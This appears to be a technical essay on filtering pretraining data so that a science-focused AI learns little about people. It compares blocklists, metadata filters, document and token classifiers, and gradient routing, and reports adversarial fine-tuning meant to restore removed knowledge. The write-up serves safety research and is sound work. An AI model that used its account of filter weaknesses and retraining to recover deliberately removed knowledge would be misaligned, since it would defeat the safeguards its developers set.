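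Density works well for finding documents that are *about* a weapon, but less well for finding a subject that is mentioned in passing. For example, a 4,400-word drug trial might name two mood questionnaires twice each, while a 190-word abstract names one questionnaire once. The trial has a density of 0.9 mentions per 1,000 words and the abstract 5.3. A cutoff of 2 would remove the abstract and keep the trial, while the two-term rule from *Deep Ignorance* would do the opposite. Keeping the trial is a worse mistake than removing the abstract if the trial has several paragraphs on the patients' state of mind.

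String matching took the least compute of the methods that Chen and colleagues tried. They left it out of their comparison of F1 scores because they had designed it to catch only some of the harmful text. When they ran it alongside a trained classifier, with each flagging documents independently, they found no consistent improvement over the classifier alone. They suggest that the classifier already caught most documents containing the listed names. The same could easily be true of human-related content, since papers that name a psychological scale are among the most obvious cases.

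### What blocklists have removed by accident

The best-studied blocklist is the one applied to C4, a large collection of web pages that many developers have used for pretraining. C4's creators wanted to remove obscene and hateful text, so they dropped every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters of similar text. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, health, law and politics. The blocklist also removed some groups' writing far more often than others'. It removed 42 percent of the pages that a dialect model classed as African American English and 32 percent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent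 of those classed as White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists on web text. They also point out that blocklists miss hateful text that contains none of the listed words.

Later studies have found similar results. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied two word lists to sentences from recent web pages that mentioned a known person. The list used for C4 removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of the mentions of Western men. One of the most frequent matches for the other list, which contained hate speech terms, was "married to". *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that the C4 list reduced every measured feature of African American Language but missed listed words that writers had respelled or partly replaced with asterisks. Replacing a word list with a model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The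 same study found that 13 of 16 automated filters, mostly trained models, were more likely to remove African American Language than White mainstream English. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes a model for filtering image-caption pairs that excludes captions with LGBTQ+ terms at higher rates.

A filter for a STEM AI is meant to remove text about people, so the accidental losses would be in other sciences. "Slave" was among the most frequent matches from Stranisci and Hardmeier's hate speech list, but engineers have long used the word for a device that another device controls. "Sex" was a frequent match from the C4 list, and filtering on it would remove research on how zebrafish become male or female.

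A keyword list made mostly of clinical terms would filter unevenly, removing a great deal of research on patients but leaving research on voters, shoppers and crowds. The model would learn less about mental illness but still learn how most people behave. Spelling is a smaller problem because scientists don't disguise words to evade filters, but a list still needs both "behaviour" and "behavior", and both "PTSD" and "post-traumatic stress disorder".

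### Removal by journal, subject code or section heading

Metadata filters use information about a paper, such as the journal it appeared in, rather than the words in it. They can catch a paper on conformity that never names a scale or a diagnosis if it appeared in a psychology journal.

Removing whole journals works best when each covers a single subject. Lucy and colleagues counted a journal or conference as specialised if at least 80 percent of its articles belonged to one subfield or if its name contained the subfield. Of about 11,000 large ones, 2,464 qualified. The definition is narrow, since a journal covering all of psychology could fail it, but the result still shows how common mixing is. Even a journal that meets the 80 percent threshold may have one article in five on something else. General journals such as *Nature* and *PLOS One* are harder to filter this way, because removing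 them would discard a lot of physics and chemistry, while keeping them would leave in a lot of psychology.

Subject codes apply to individual papers, so they can sort the contents of a general journal, but many are wrong. Lucy and colleagues used labels from the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of publications. Fewer than two-thirds of the papers from ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had the label "natural language processing". At ICML, a leading conference on machine learning, the most common label was "mathematics". The most characteristic words of papers labelled "communication" were "saccade" (a rapid eye movement), "stimuli" and "cues", so a developer who dropped these papers to remove research on media and persuasion would probably remove a lot of research on vision.

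Section headings allow a filter to cut part of a paper and keep the rest. Developers could delete every section called "Participants", "Questionnaires" or "Acknowledgements" from a drug trial and leave the chemistry. But text extracted from PDF files often loses its headings. Headings also differ between journals, and "Methods" may cover both recruiting volunteers and calibrating an instrument. Deleting "Participants" would still leave information about people in other sections, such as a note in the results that patients stopped taking their tablets once they felt well. It would also remove text unnecessarily when the section contains only ages and blood pressures.

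Developers could combine these methods by removing any paper that either a blocklist or a metadata filter flags. If the blocklist had a recall of 70 percent and the metadata filter 80 percent, and their misses were unrelated, the pair would miss only 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 percent of the target papers, but it would also add together most of their false positives. The misses are probably related, though. Both filters would probably miss the paper on the stadium crowd because it is written as physics.

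## Trained classifiers that score whole documents

A blocklist treats "stress" the same way in a paper on welds and a paper on exams. A classifier can learn to tell the two apart from labelled examples, which show which combinations of words go with the target content. It can also give a high score to a paper that contains no term on the blocklist. For their filter against weapons knowledge, Chen and colleagues tried four kinds of classifier alongside their list of names. The classifiers differ in how much context they use, and the compute they need varies by several orders of magnitude.

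### Four ways to score a document

FastText, the cheapest of the four, cuts a document into pairs of neighbouring words. "Operators missed the alarm" becomes "operators missed", "missed the" and "the alarm". During training, every pair acquires a short list of numbers. The classifier averages these lists over the whole document and turns the average into a score. In effect each pair has a weight, and the score depends on the mean weight z:

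score = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Because fastText averages over the whole document, it has the same weakness as a density rule and can give a long document a lower score than a short one that contains less psychology. If pairs typical of psychology have a weight of +6 and all others −1, an abstract with 190 pairs, 40 of them psychological, has a mean of 0.47 and a score of 0.62. A drug trial with 4,400 pairs has five times as many psychological pairs, 200, but a mean of −0.68 and a score of 0.34.

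An encoder is a language model that reads a stretch of text all at once and represents each word according to the words around it, so "stress" gets a different representation next to "weld" than next to "exam". To make a classifier, developers add a final layer that outputs a single score, then fine-tune the model (train it further) on documents labelled as target or not. Chen and colleagues did much the same with a small language model.

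A large general-purpose model needs no such training. The developer gives the model a document and written rules for what belongs to the target, then asks whether the document falls under them. The probability the model assigns to "yes" can serve as the score. To change the definition, the developer only has to edit the rules, whereas a fine-tuned classifier would need new labels and retraining.

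The last method, holdout loss, compares how well two models predict the same document. One is a general language model. The other, which Chen and colleagues call a canary model, has specialised in the target. They made one by fine-tuning a model on hazardous documents and another by simply putting hazardous documents in the prompt as examples. The score is the difference between the average penalties per token:

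score = average of (−log p_general) − average of (−log p_specialised)

In the sentence about volunteers who agree to a small request and then to a larger one, suppose the general model gives "larger" a probability of 0.2 and a model specialised in psychology gives it 0.5. The penalties are then 1.61 and 0.69, so this token adds 0.92 to the total before averaging. The general model is included because some text is easy for any model to predict. A page of boilerplate, for example, has a low penalty under both models, so the difference is close to zero.

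Holdout loss needs examples of the target but no labelled examples of anything else. However, a model specialised in psychology papers also gets better at predicting how psychologists report statistics, so an agricultural trial analysed in the same way might get a fairly high score, while the paper on the stadium crowd might not because it describes densities and flows.

### What each method costs

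Chen and colleagues describe fastText as orders of magnitude cheaper than their small fine-tuned model, which was much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model. They judged the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus. The prompted classifier and holdout loss both used Sonnet, and holdout loss needs two models to process every document.

Developers often run methods that need little compute first. littlelearner-ll's *LittleCurriculum Filter* uses five stages to select text at the level of an American primary school. The first stage uses a table of the ages at which children learn particular words, the second a 57-megabyte fastText classifier, and the third a 299-megabyte encoder.

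*Deep Ignorance* itemises the compute used to filter data with a blocklist followed by an encoder. It measures compute in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a model. Training one of the paper's language models took about 3.14 × 10²² of these operations.

| Job | Operations | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing labels and training text with Llama 3.3 70B | 1.78 × 10²⁰ | 0.57% |
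| Training the encoder | 6.1 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Scoring flagged pretraining documents | 6.9 × 10¹⁹ | 0.22% |
| Scoring flagged annealing documents | 7.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Total | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 0.83% |

About two thirds of the compute went to preparation, which a developer does only once. A version that used less compute, in which the encoder processed only the annealing documents, came to 0.61 percent. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors.

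These figures also give a rough estimate of the compute needed to drop the blocklist and have the encoder score every document. The encoder scored 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the annealing documents. If the remaining documents are about as long, scoring all of them would take roughly 9 × 10²⁰ operations, and preparation would bring the total to about 3.5 percent of training compute. The true figure is probably lower, because the flagged documents are probably longer than average, since long documents have more chances to contain two listed terms. The percentage would be smaller still for a larger language model, because the encoder can stay the same size. This is little enough compute that a developer can drop a blocklist that misses a lot, as one for human-related content probably would.

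### Anthropic's comparison and its reversal

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they used a language model to write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless half by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of academic subjects. A "helpful-only" version of the same model, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests, wrote the harmful half by answering questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction.

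The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier had the highest F1, 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94. That gap is weak evidence of which one would leave more hazardous text in a corpus. An F1 of 0.96 is compatible with any recall from 0.92 to 1, and an F1 of 0.94 with any recall from 0.89 to 1, so the fine-tuned model could have missed fewer hazardous documents. The test may also have favoured Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was judging text that it or its helpful-only version had written.

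They filtered the real corpus with the fine-tuned model, both alone and with the prompted classifier as a second step. They then trained language models on the filtered data and tested them on WMDP's questions about hazardous knowledge. Filtering with the fine-tuned model alone lowered the score. Although the prompted classifier had done best on the test documents, adding it produced a model that scored slightly higher on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered data.

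Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones, so success on the test set didn't carry over. A synthetic document answers a single question that is either hazardous or not, whereas a real review article may have one dangerous paragraph among forty harmless ones. The second is that harm is hard to define in a prompt, while a fine-tuned model can learn from labelled examples distinctions that nobody managed to put into words.

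Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment can't separate them. Comparing the two classifiers on a few hundred real documents labeled by experts would help. If the prompted classifier did badly even on short, clear documents, the prompt would be the more likely cause. Neither explanation accounts for the slight increase in hazardous knowledge, which could be noise.

The result is less surprising given that even a good second step can only restore removed documents. This reduces false positives, but it will also let some hazardous documents back in.

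They also read samples of the documents the filter flagged and found that these contained the hazardous information they wanted to remove. This suggests that the filter was precise, but you can't tell what it missed by reading only flagged documents.

Anyone who builds a filter for human-related content could run into the same problem. A language model asked to write test documents would probably produce half on conformity and half on thermodynamics, which nearly any classifier could separate. An epidemic model with three pages on how fear changes people's habits would be much harder to classify, and a synthetic test set is unlikely to contain one unless someone asks for it.

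### A fine-tuned encoder for hazardous biology

The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a recent encoder that can read up to 8,192 tokens at a time. The developers also tried the older encoders BERT and SciBERT (which specialises in scientific text), but both did worse, probably because they can't read such long passages.

They trained the classifier on 198,184 documents:

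| Source | Target | Not target |
|---|---|---|
| Original papers and other texts | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewritten versions | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web documents labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

The original documents were almost all scientific papers, and the developers worried that a classifier trained only on these would fail to recognise the same knowledge in a news article or lecture notes. They had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite each target paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. It also rewrote a sample of the general biology papers. The developers kept all versions of a paper together in either the training or the test data, because a classifier trained on a paper will easily recognise a rewritten copy. They used texts on economics, law, physics, chemistry and computer security as further examples of what to keep.

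About 71 percent of the rewritten documents belong to the target, compared with 21 percent of the originals. A classifier could therefore learn to treat Llama's writing style as a sign of hazardous biology and score machine-written text on harmless subjects too high. Rewriting the same share of target and non-target documents would avoid this.

To make the training data more like the corpus, the developers also had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged. They first tuned its prompt on documents whose labels they already knew, a sensible precaution given Anthropic's trouble with prompting. Llama assigned only 11.4 percent of the flagged documents to the target class and classified the rest as harmless.

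### Long papers and the choice of threshold

When a document is too long for ModernBERT, the filter splits it into chunks, scores each one separately and removes the whole document if any chunk passes the threshold. If the filter averaged the scores instead, two hundred harmless pages in a thesis could outweigh ten hazardous ones. But scoring by chunk makes longer documents more likely to be removed by mistake. If each harmless chunk has a 3 percent chance of passing the threshold, and errors on different chunks are independent, a harmless thesis with ten chunks has a 26 percent chance of being removed (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

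Chunks of this size help little with ordinary papers. An average peS2o paper has about 4,400 words and would usually fit into one chunk, so the surrounding chemistry could still outweigh a single paragraph on patients who stopped taking their tablets in the chunk's score. A filter for human-related content would probably need much shorter chunks.

The developers tried two thresholds:

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
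|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | not reported | 4.96% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

A threshold of 0.5 comes close to reproducing Llama's labels. The blocklist flagged 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. If 11.4 percent of the flagged documents belong to the target, that is about 0.96 percent of all pretraining documents, and the filter removed 0.94 percent. A threshold of 0.0105 removes any document that the classifier gives at least a 1.05 percent chance of belonging to the target. It removed about 4.4 million annealing documents, compared with 1.8 million at 0.5. If the scores are roughly accurate as probabilities, most of the extra 2.6 million did not belong to the target, since they all scored below 0.5.

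Removing them still seems to have been worthwhile. In results published with *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, one of the language models that the research group EleutherAI released with the paper, the model filtered at 0.5 kept more proxy knowledge than the one filtered at 0.0105. The developers were surprised by how little harm heavy filtering did, and they conclude in their summary of *Deep Ignorance* that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

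They chose the threshold of 0.0105 because it removed about 5 percent of the annealing data, not because it met a target for recall. They didn't tune it further because they worried about overfitting the filter to their data. The same threshold wouldn't be useful with another classifier. Chen and colleagues chose 0.939 for theirs, but comparing the two numbers doesn't show which filter is more lenient, because the two classifiers spread their scores differently.

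The conference version and the preprint of *Deep Ignorance* both report precision and recall for the blocklist but not for the classifier, although the 30,330 labelled test documents could have been used to calculate them for the classifier too. The paper does show some of the removed documents. Most of those from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably harmless. A translation exercise that mentioned drought monitoring was probably harmless too. The classifier may have removed it because the exercise was half in French and the classifier had been trained only on English. On scientific papers, the classifier mostly agreed with the blocklist, so the second stage made less difference there.

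### The recall of a two-stage filter

The missing recall figure matters because a two-stage filter removes a target document only if both stages flag it. The recall of the whole filter is therefore a product:

recall = (share of target documents that stage 1 flags) × (share of *those* that stage 2 flags)

The blocklist's recall was about 98 percent. If the classifier caught 95 percent of the target documents that the blocklist passed on to it, the whole filter would have a recall of 93 percent. If it caught 80 percent, the recall would be 78 percent. Adding more stages would lower recall further. If five stages each caught 95 percent of the target documents that reached them, and all five had to agree before a document was removed, the filter would remove only 77 percent of the target.

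The second factor in the formula, the classifier's recall, is easy to get wrong. Developers have to measure it on the human-related documents that stage 1 flags, which tend to be the obvious cases. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 human-related papers and a blocklist flags 700 of them. The classifier recognises 630 of those 700, or 90 percent, but only half of the 300 that the blocklist missed, since they have fewer telltale words. The two-stage filter's recall is therefore 0.70 × 0.90 = 63 percent. Using the classifier's recall on all 1,000 human-related papers, which is 78 percent, would wrongly give 55 percent.

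Suppose also that the blocklist flags 2,000 harmless papers and the classifier 500, with 300 flagged by both. Developers could then combine the two in several ways:

| Filter | Human-related papers removed | Harmless papers removed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 700 | 2,000 | 70% | 26% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 630 | 300 | 63% | 68% |
| Classifier alone | 780 | 500 | 78% | 61% |
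| Either one | 850 | 2,200 | 85% | 28% |

With these invented numbers, the two-stage filter has the best precision and the worst recall. It makes sense for hazardous biology, where the blocklist misses very little and the classifier can skip more than 90 percent of the documents. For human-related content, the classifier alone would be better, though it would use a few percent of training compute. Removing whatever either the blocklist or the classifier flags would be better still for a developer who can do without the harmless papers this would also remove. It could also save compute, because the classifier wouldn't need to score papers the blocklist had already removed.

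### Training examples for human-related content

Psychology papers would be the easiest positive examples to collect, because Semantic Scholar has already labelled hundreds of thousands of them. A classifier trained on these alone, with physics and chemistry papers as negatives, would probably do very well on a test set of the same kind. But it could learn to recognize either text about people or the typical features of psychology journal articles, such as participants, questionnaires, effect sizes and a discussion of limitations. The journal features are easier to learn and would be enough to sort the training data almost perfectly.

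Such a classifier would miss a good deal of human-related content in engineering papers. A hypothetical paper on driver assistance might report that the delay before braking rises from 1.2 to 1.8 seconds while a message is on the dashboard display. This is a finding about drivers' attention, but it reads like a component specification. A paper on electricity demand might report that peak load fell in buildings whose bills showed the neighbours' consumption. The effect comes from people comparing themselves with others, but the paper could describe it entirely in kilowatts.

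Ecology has similar cases. Suppose a paper on fish stocks describes what happened when researchers closed part of a bay to fishing and sent patrols. Reported catches from the closed area dropped to zero, but boats landed as much fish as before at the nearest port. A psychology classifier might well score this paper near zero, because nearly all of its vocabulary comes from marine biology. Yet the paper also shows that people may hide what they are doing when they know someone is checking, which the builders of a STEM AI would especially not want the model to learn.

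Positive examples should come from every science in the corpus and include papers that annotators graded 2 as well as those graded 3. Each needs a negative example from the same field that resembles it except in the human content. Without these hard negatives, the classifier could learn to remove all traffic engineering or all fisheries research.

| Field | Positive example | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|
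| Traffic engineering | drivers brake later on roads they know | data packets queue at a busy router |
| Ecology | fishers move to waters without patrols | seals move to waters without sharks |
| Medicine | patients stop taking tablets once they feel well | the drug leaves the bloodstream within nine hours |
| Robotics | people trust a robot more after it apologises | robots build a shared map without a leader |
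| Neuroscience | volunteers choose between two payments | a current crosses the membrane of a nerve cell |

A large share of the negatives should come from animal behaviour, because it uses the vocabulary of psychology more than any other field that the filter should keep. Some texts used as negatives in *Deep Ignorance*, particularly those on economics and law, would have to become positives.

Rewriting could help here too, especially if a model restates findings about people in the language of other sciences. For example, "strangers keep their distance" could become a description of a repulsive force between particles. Turning psychology papers into lectures and exams would be less useful, because it would only teach the classifier that psychology can appear in those formats. The model should also rewrite an equal number of negatives, for the reason given earlier, and the test set should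 consist of real papers.

To test how far the classifier has learned to recognise content about people rather than particular journals, developers could leave one field, such as ecology, out of the training data and then measure recall on it. If the classifier catches 90 percent of the human-related papers in the fields it trained on but only 40 percent in ecology, it will probably do just as badly in any other field that the annotators overlooked. Adding ecology papers to the training data would fix recall in ecology but not in those other fields.

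Even a well-trained classifier would have trouble with the fisheries paper if only two of its sixty paragraphs are about evading patrols. A low score might be reasonable for the document as a whole, but it would leave those two paragraphs in the corpus.

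## Filtering passages and tokens instead of whole papers

A filter that removes the fisheries paper also discards 58 paragraphs of marine biology, and one that keeps it leaves in two paragraphs on how people evade patrols. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because a document filter can only keep or remove the whole paper. This invented abstract has the same problem on a smaller scale:

1. We coated steel door handles with a film of titanium nitride two micrometres thick.
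2. The film made the surface ten times harder and survived 50,000 turns of the handle.
3. Forty volunteers judged the coated handles cleaner than bare steel, although swabs found the same number of bacteria on both.
4. Volunteers who had heard that a hospital chose the coating judged it cleaner still.
5. We recommend a matte film, because fingerprints show on a glossy one.

Sentences 3 and 4 show that people misjudge how clean a surface is and that a hospital's choice influences them. Sentence 5 doesn't mention people, but it implies that they dislike seeing fingerprints.

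Web pages often mix medical and non-medical text. In the pages that Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged as medical, only about half the tokens were medical. Overall, 77 percent of pages contained at least one medical token. The classifier flagged fewer than a quarter of these, and the rest would have stayed in the corpus. Models can learn even from short passages. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents.

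One remedy is to score each paragraph or sentence separately and remove only those that pass the threshold. But a short passage gives a classifier little context. A reader can infer evasion from "Landings at the nearest port did not change" only if they know that patrols had just closed part of the bay. A single sentence can also contain both human-related and other content. Removing sentence 3, for example, would discard the bacteria count along with the volunteers' opinion. Token-level filtering tries to avoid both problems by judging each token separately, using the surrounding text as context.

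### Labelling single tokens

A token classifier learns from labelled tokens, and labelling millions by hand would take far too long. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers that means little to people. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. Many features respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as references to health or research on a particular drug.

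The labelling had three steps:

1. Rathi and Radford took an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's model Gemma 2 9B. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged from the description whether the feature was medical. After they discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly, at least four standard deviations above the mean. One feature wasn't enough, because some were vague and some descriptions were poor.
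3. They then extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active at all, and repeated this until nothing changed. The aim was to label whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", and not just "catheter".

Rathi and Radford chose the cutoffs mostly by looking at the results, and the labels still contained systematic errors. Labeling human-related content would start from autoencoder features for subjects such as persuasion, emotion or trust. They warn that autoencoders built for small models may not have varied enough features for harder subjects.

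### A classifier that reads in both directions

Running Gemma and its autoencoder over an entire pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels. They trained it on 8.2 million tokens from 128,000 documents, half of them medical.

The classifier needs the words on both sides of a token. In "Stress rose before the exam", a model that reads from left to right has no context when it reaches "Stress". Rathi and Radford therefore trained two small language models, one to predict text forwards and the other backwards, and joined their internal representations of each token. They then fitted a linear probe, which turns a weighted sum of the numbers in the joined representation into a score.

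| Model under the probe | F1, validation set | F1, test set |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, 395 million parameters | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| Small encoder trained from scratch, 65 million | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Two-directional model, 61 million size | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same, with half its training text from PubMed | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Two-directional model, 113 million size | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| Two-directional model, 224 million size | 0.856 | 0.894 |

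*Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned ModernBERT-large, whereas Rathi and Radford left the encoder unchanged and trained only the probe. Its score of 0.812 therefore doesn't show how well a fine-tuned version would classify tokens. For a scientific corpus, the validation column is probably the better guide, because about three quarters of the documents behind the validation set are academic, while the test set is entirely educational web pages.

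Rathi and Radford also trained a document classifier on the same two-directional model, and it reached an F1 of 0.941 on the test set, compared with 0.894 for the token classifier. These scores don't show which is the better filter, because they measure agreement with different labels. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the documents, and the autoencoder labelled the tokens. The document score also counts whole pages, so flagging a medical page is fully correct even if half its tokens are harmless, and missing a medical sentence on a page about farming doesn't lower the score.

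Suppose a corpus has 100 pages of 1,000 tokens each. Twenty pages are about medicine and contain 500 medical tokens each, and the other 80 contain 50 each. A document classifier that flags exactly those 20 pages has a page-level F1 of 1. It removes 20,000 tokens, of which 10,000 are medical, and leaves 4,000 medical tokens in the corpus. Measured in tokens, its precision is 0.50, its recall is 0.71 and its F1 is 0.59.

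### Loss masking and token removal

Once the classifier has flagged the tokens, developers can treat them in two ways. Loss masking leaves the text intact but excludes the flagged tokens from the training penalty:

penalty = sum over all tokens of m × (−log p)

Here m is 0 for flagged tokens and 1 for all others, so training never rewards the model for predicting a flagged token. Token removal does the same and also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the original token never appears in the model's input.

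Masking lets the model read the harmless words in context, but the model can also learn from that context. In sentence 3, the model would read that volunteers judged the coated handles cleaner and would then learn to predict "although swabs found the same number of bacteria". Knowledge that people's impressions of cleanliness are often wrong would help predict that continuation, so training could strengthen that knowledge even though every word about the volunteers is masked. Removing the words prevents this but leaves broken sentences.

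### What the trained models lost

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. To express the effect of filtering, they asked how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical papers as badly as the filtered one:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

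For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and around 30-fold for document filtering. Both figures grew with model size. The exact figure of 7,000 is less certain than the large gap between the two methods, because it seems to rely on extending the curve below the smallest model trained. The largest model had about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest and trained on about 30 times as much text, so it used only about 900 times the compute.

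The measure also favours token filtering, which directly stops a model from learning to predict medical words. A model could be bad at that and still know some medicine, so Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. The filtered models scored close to chance, and token filtering lowered scores on the US exam further than document filtering did. Token filtering also slightly reduced the models' biology knowledge, but when they varied the thresholds for models with 521 million parameters, it consistently did less harm to biology than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

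In free-form answers to consumers' health questions, the models trained with token filtering were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine left out psychology, so the model was probably trained on a good deal of text about peer pressure and very little about food poisoning.

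The two forms of token filtering differed most under adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to restore knowledge deliberately left out of a model. Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. The model with token removal needed about four times as much medical text as the one with loss masking, and nearly nine times as much as the one with document filtering. This suggests that a model still learns something from masked words through their context.

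Filtering also has to start early. Masking was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford began it only after 40 percent of training. A developer who switched from a mixed corpus to a filtered one partway through training would lose most of the benefit.

The filtered models could still recognise medical text. A probe on their internal representations separated medical tokens from others almost as well as a probe on an unfiltered model. After training to refuse health questions, the model with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused other requests. The document-filtered model refused health questions and other requests almost equally often. If the token-removal result carries over to human-related content, developers could train a STEM AI to decline questions about people without teaching it much about them.

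### Learning from weak labels

All these results depend on the autoencoder's labels, which may be hard to reproduce for human-related content. Rathi and Radford tested two substitutes.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole documents or sentences, and each token inherited the label of the text around it. Every word in "The film cracked in frost" would count as human-related if the document did. A token classifier trained on these coarse labels was only slightly worse than one trained on the autoencoder's labels. Language models trained on the data it filtered learned slightly more medicine than those trained on data filtered by the other classifier, and the gap was wider for larger models. So annotators who can agree on sentences may not need to label single words.

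In the other test, a weak classifier built on a 13-million-parameter model labelled half of the training documents, and the 224-million-parameter model learned from those labels. The larger classifier did better than the weak one at classifying tokens but consistently worse at classifying documents. Part of the reason may be that 128,000 documents yielded 8.2 million labelled tokens, and scattered mistakes affect a classifier less when it has many examples. Even with many examples, a classifier would probably copy mistakes that follow a rule, such as labelling every crowd simulation harmless.

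A classifier that perfectly recognised text about a subject could still miss other text that helps a model learn it. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier detects medical knowledge, while the aim is to remove whatever improves medical ability, which may include text that doesn't look medical. Sentence 5 would probably get past a filter for human-related content for this reason.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

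Filtering of any kind works less well when labels are wrong, as Rathi and Radford confirmed by deliberately corrupting their own labels. Gradient routing is meant to tolerate such errors by training the model on all the data and controlling where in the network it stores what it learns.

Training normally adjusts all of a model's parameters after each batch of text. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked or weakened some of these adjustments so that text on the target subject mainly changed a part of the network reserved for it. They deleted that part after training.

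This still requires labels, and a developer with labels could filter the text instead. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing also catches some unlabelled target text, an effect they call absorption. Suppose the reserved part has learned from labelled psychology papers how people respond to pressure. When the model reads an unlabelled paper on the same subject, the reserved part is active and already predicts much of the text. The penalty is then small, so training should do little to build the same knowledge elsewhere in the model.

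In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in a model's internal representation. Afterwards, that position was also strongly associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had never routed. In another, they tried to make a small model unlearn stories that mentioned forests or trees. Routing removed more than filtering did when they labelled only some of these stories, but filtering was the most resistant to retraining when they labelled all of them. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew as they routed more text.

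Their results were less clearly successful with a larger model of 0.7 billion parameters, in which they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved part at first harmed the model's performance on ordinary text even more than on virology. After a little training on ordinary text to repair the damage and some retraining on two virology documents, the loss was 0.18 higher on virology than before the deletion and 0.03 higher on ordinary text. Almost all of the difference remained when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those words.

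Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking. It sorts documents into three groups:

| Label | Reserved part during reading | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Target | on | reserved part only |
| Harmless | off | the rest only |
| Uncertain | on | both |

Reading some harmless text with the reserved part switched off teaches the rest of the network to manage without it.

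They first tried to remove Spanish from models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish stories, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the network reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. With filtering, the leakage is 100 percent by definition, because a model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

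Shilov and colleagues then checked whether absorption was the cause. They gave a trained model unlabelled stories and measured how strongly each would change the model's parameters. Spanish stories changed the reserved part much more than English ones did, as expected if absorption was occurring. In the rest of the network the difference was slight, so the size of the changes can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked. The researchers suggest that the direction of the changes also matters.

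Their test on English Wikipedia is closer to filtering a real corpus. They tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the tokens, using one topic label per article. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to predict each kind of text as well as the filtered model does. A negative figure means it would need more.

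| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Selective gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge and damaged neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did. However, it made the model slightly worse at everything else, whereas the filters made it better because the same compute went into training on the remaining text. It resisted adversarial fine-tuning for as long as the strict filter did and slightly longer than the weak one.

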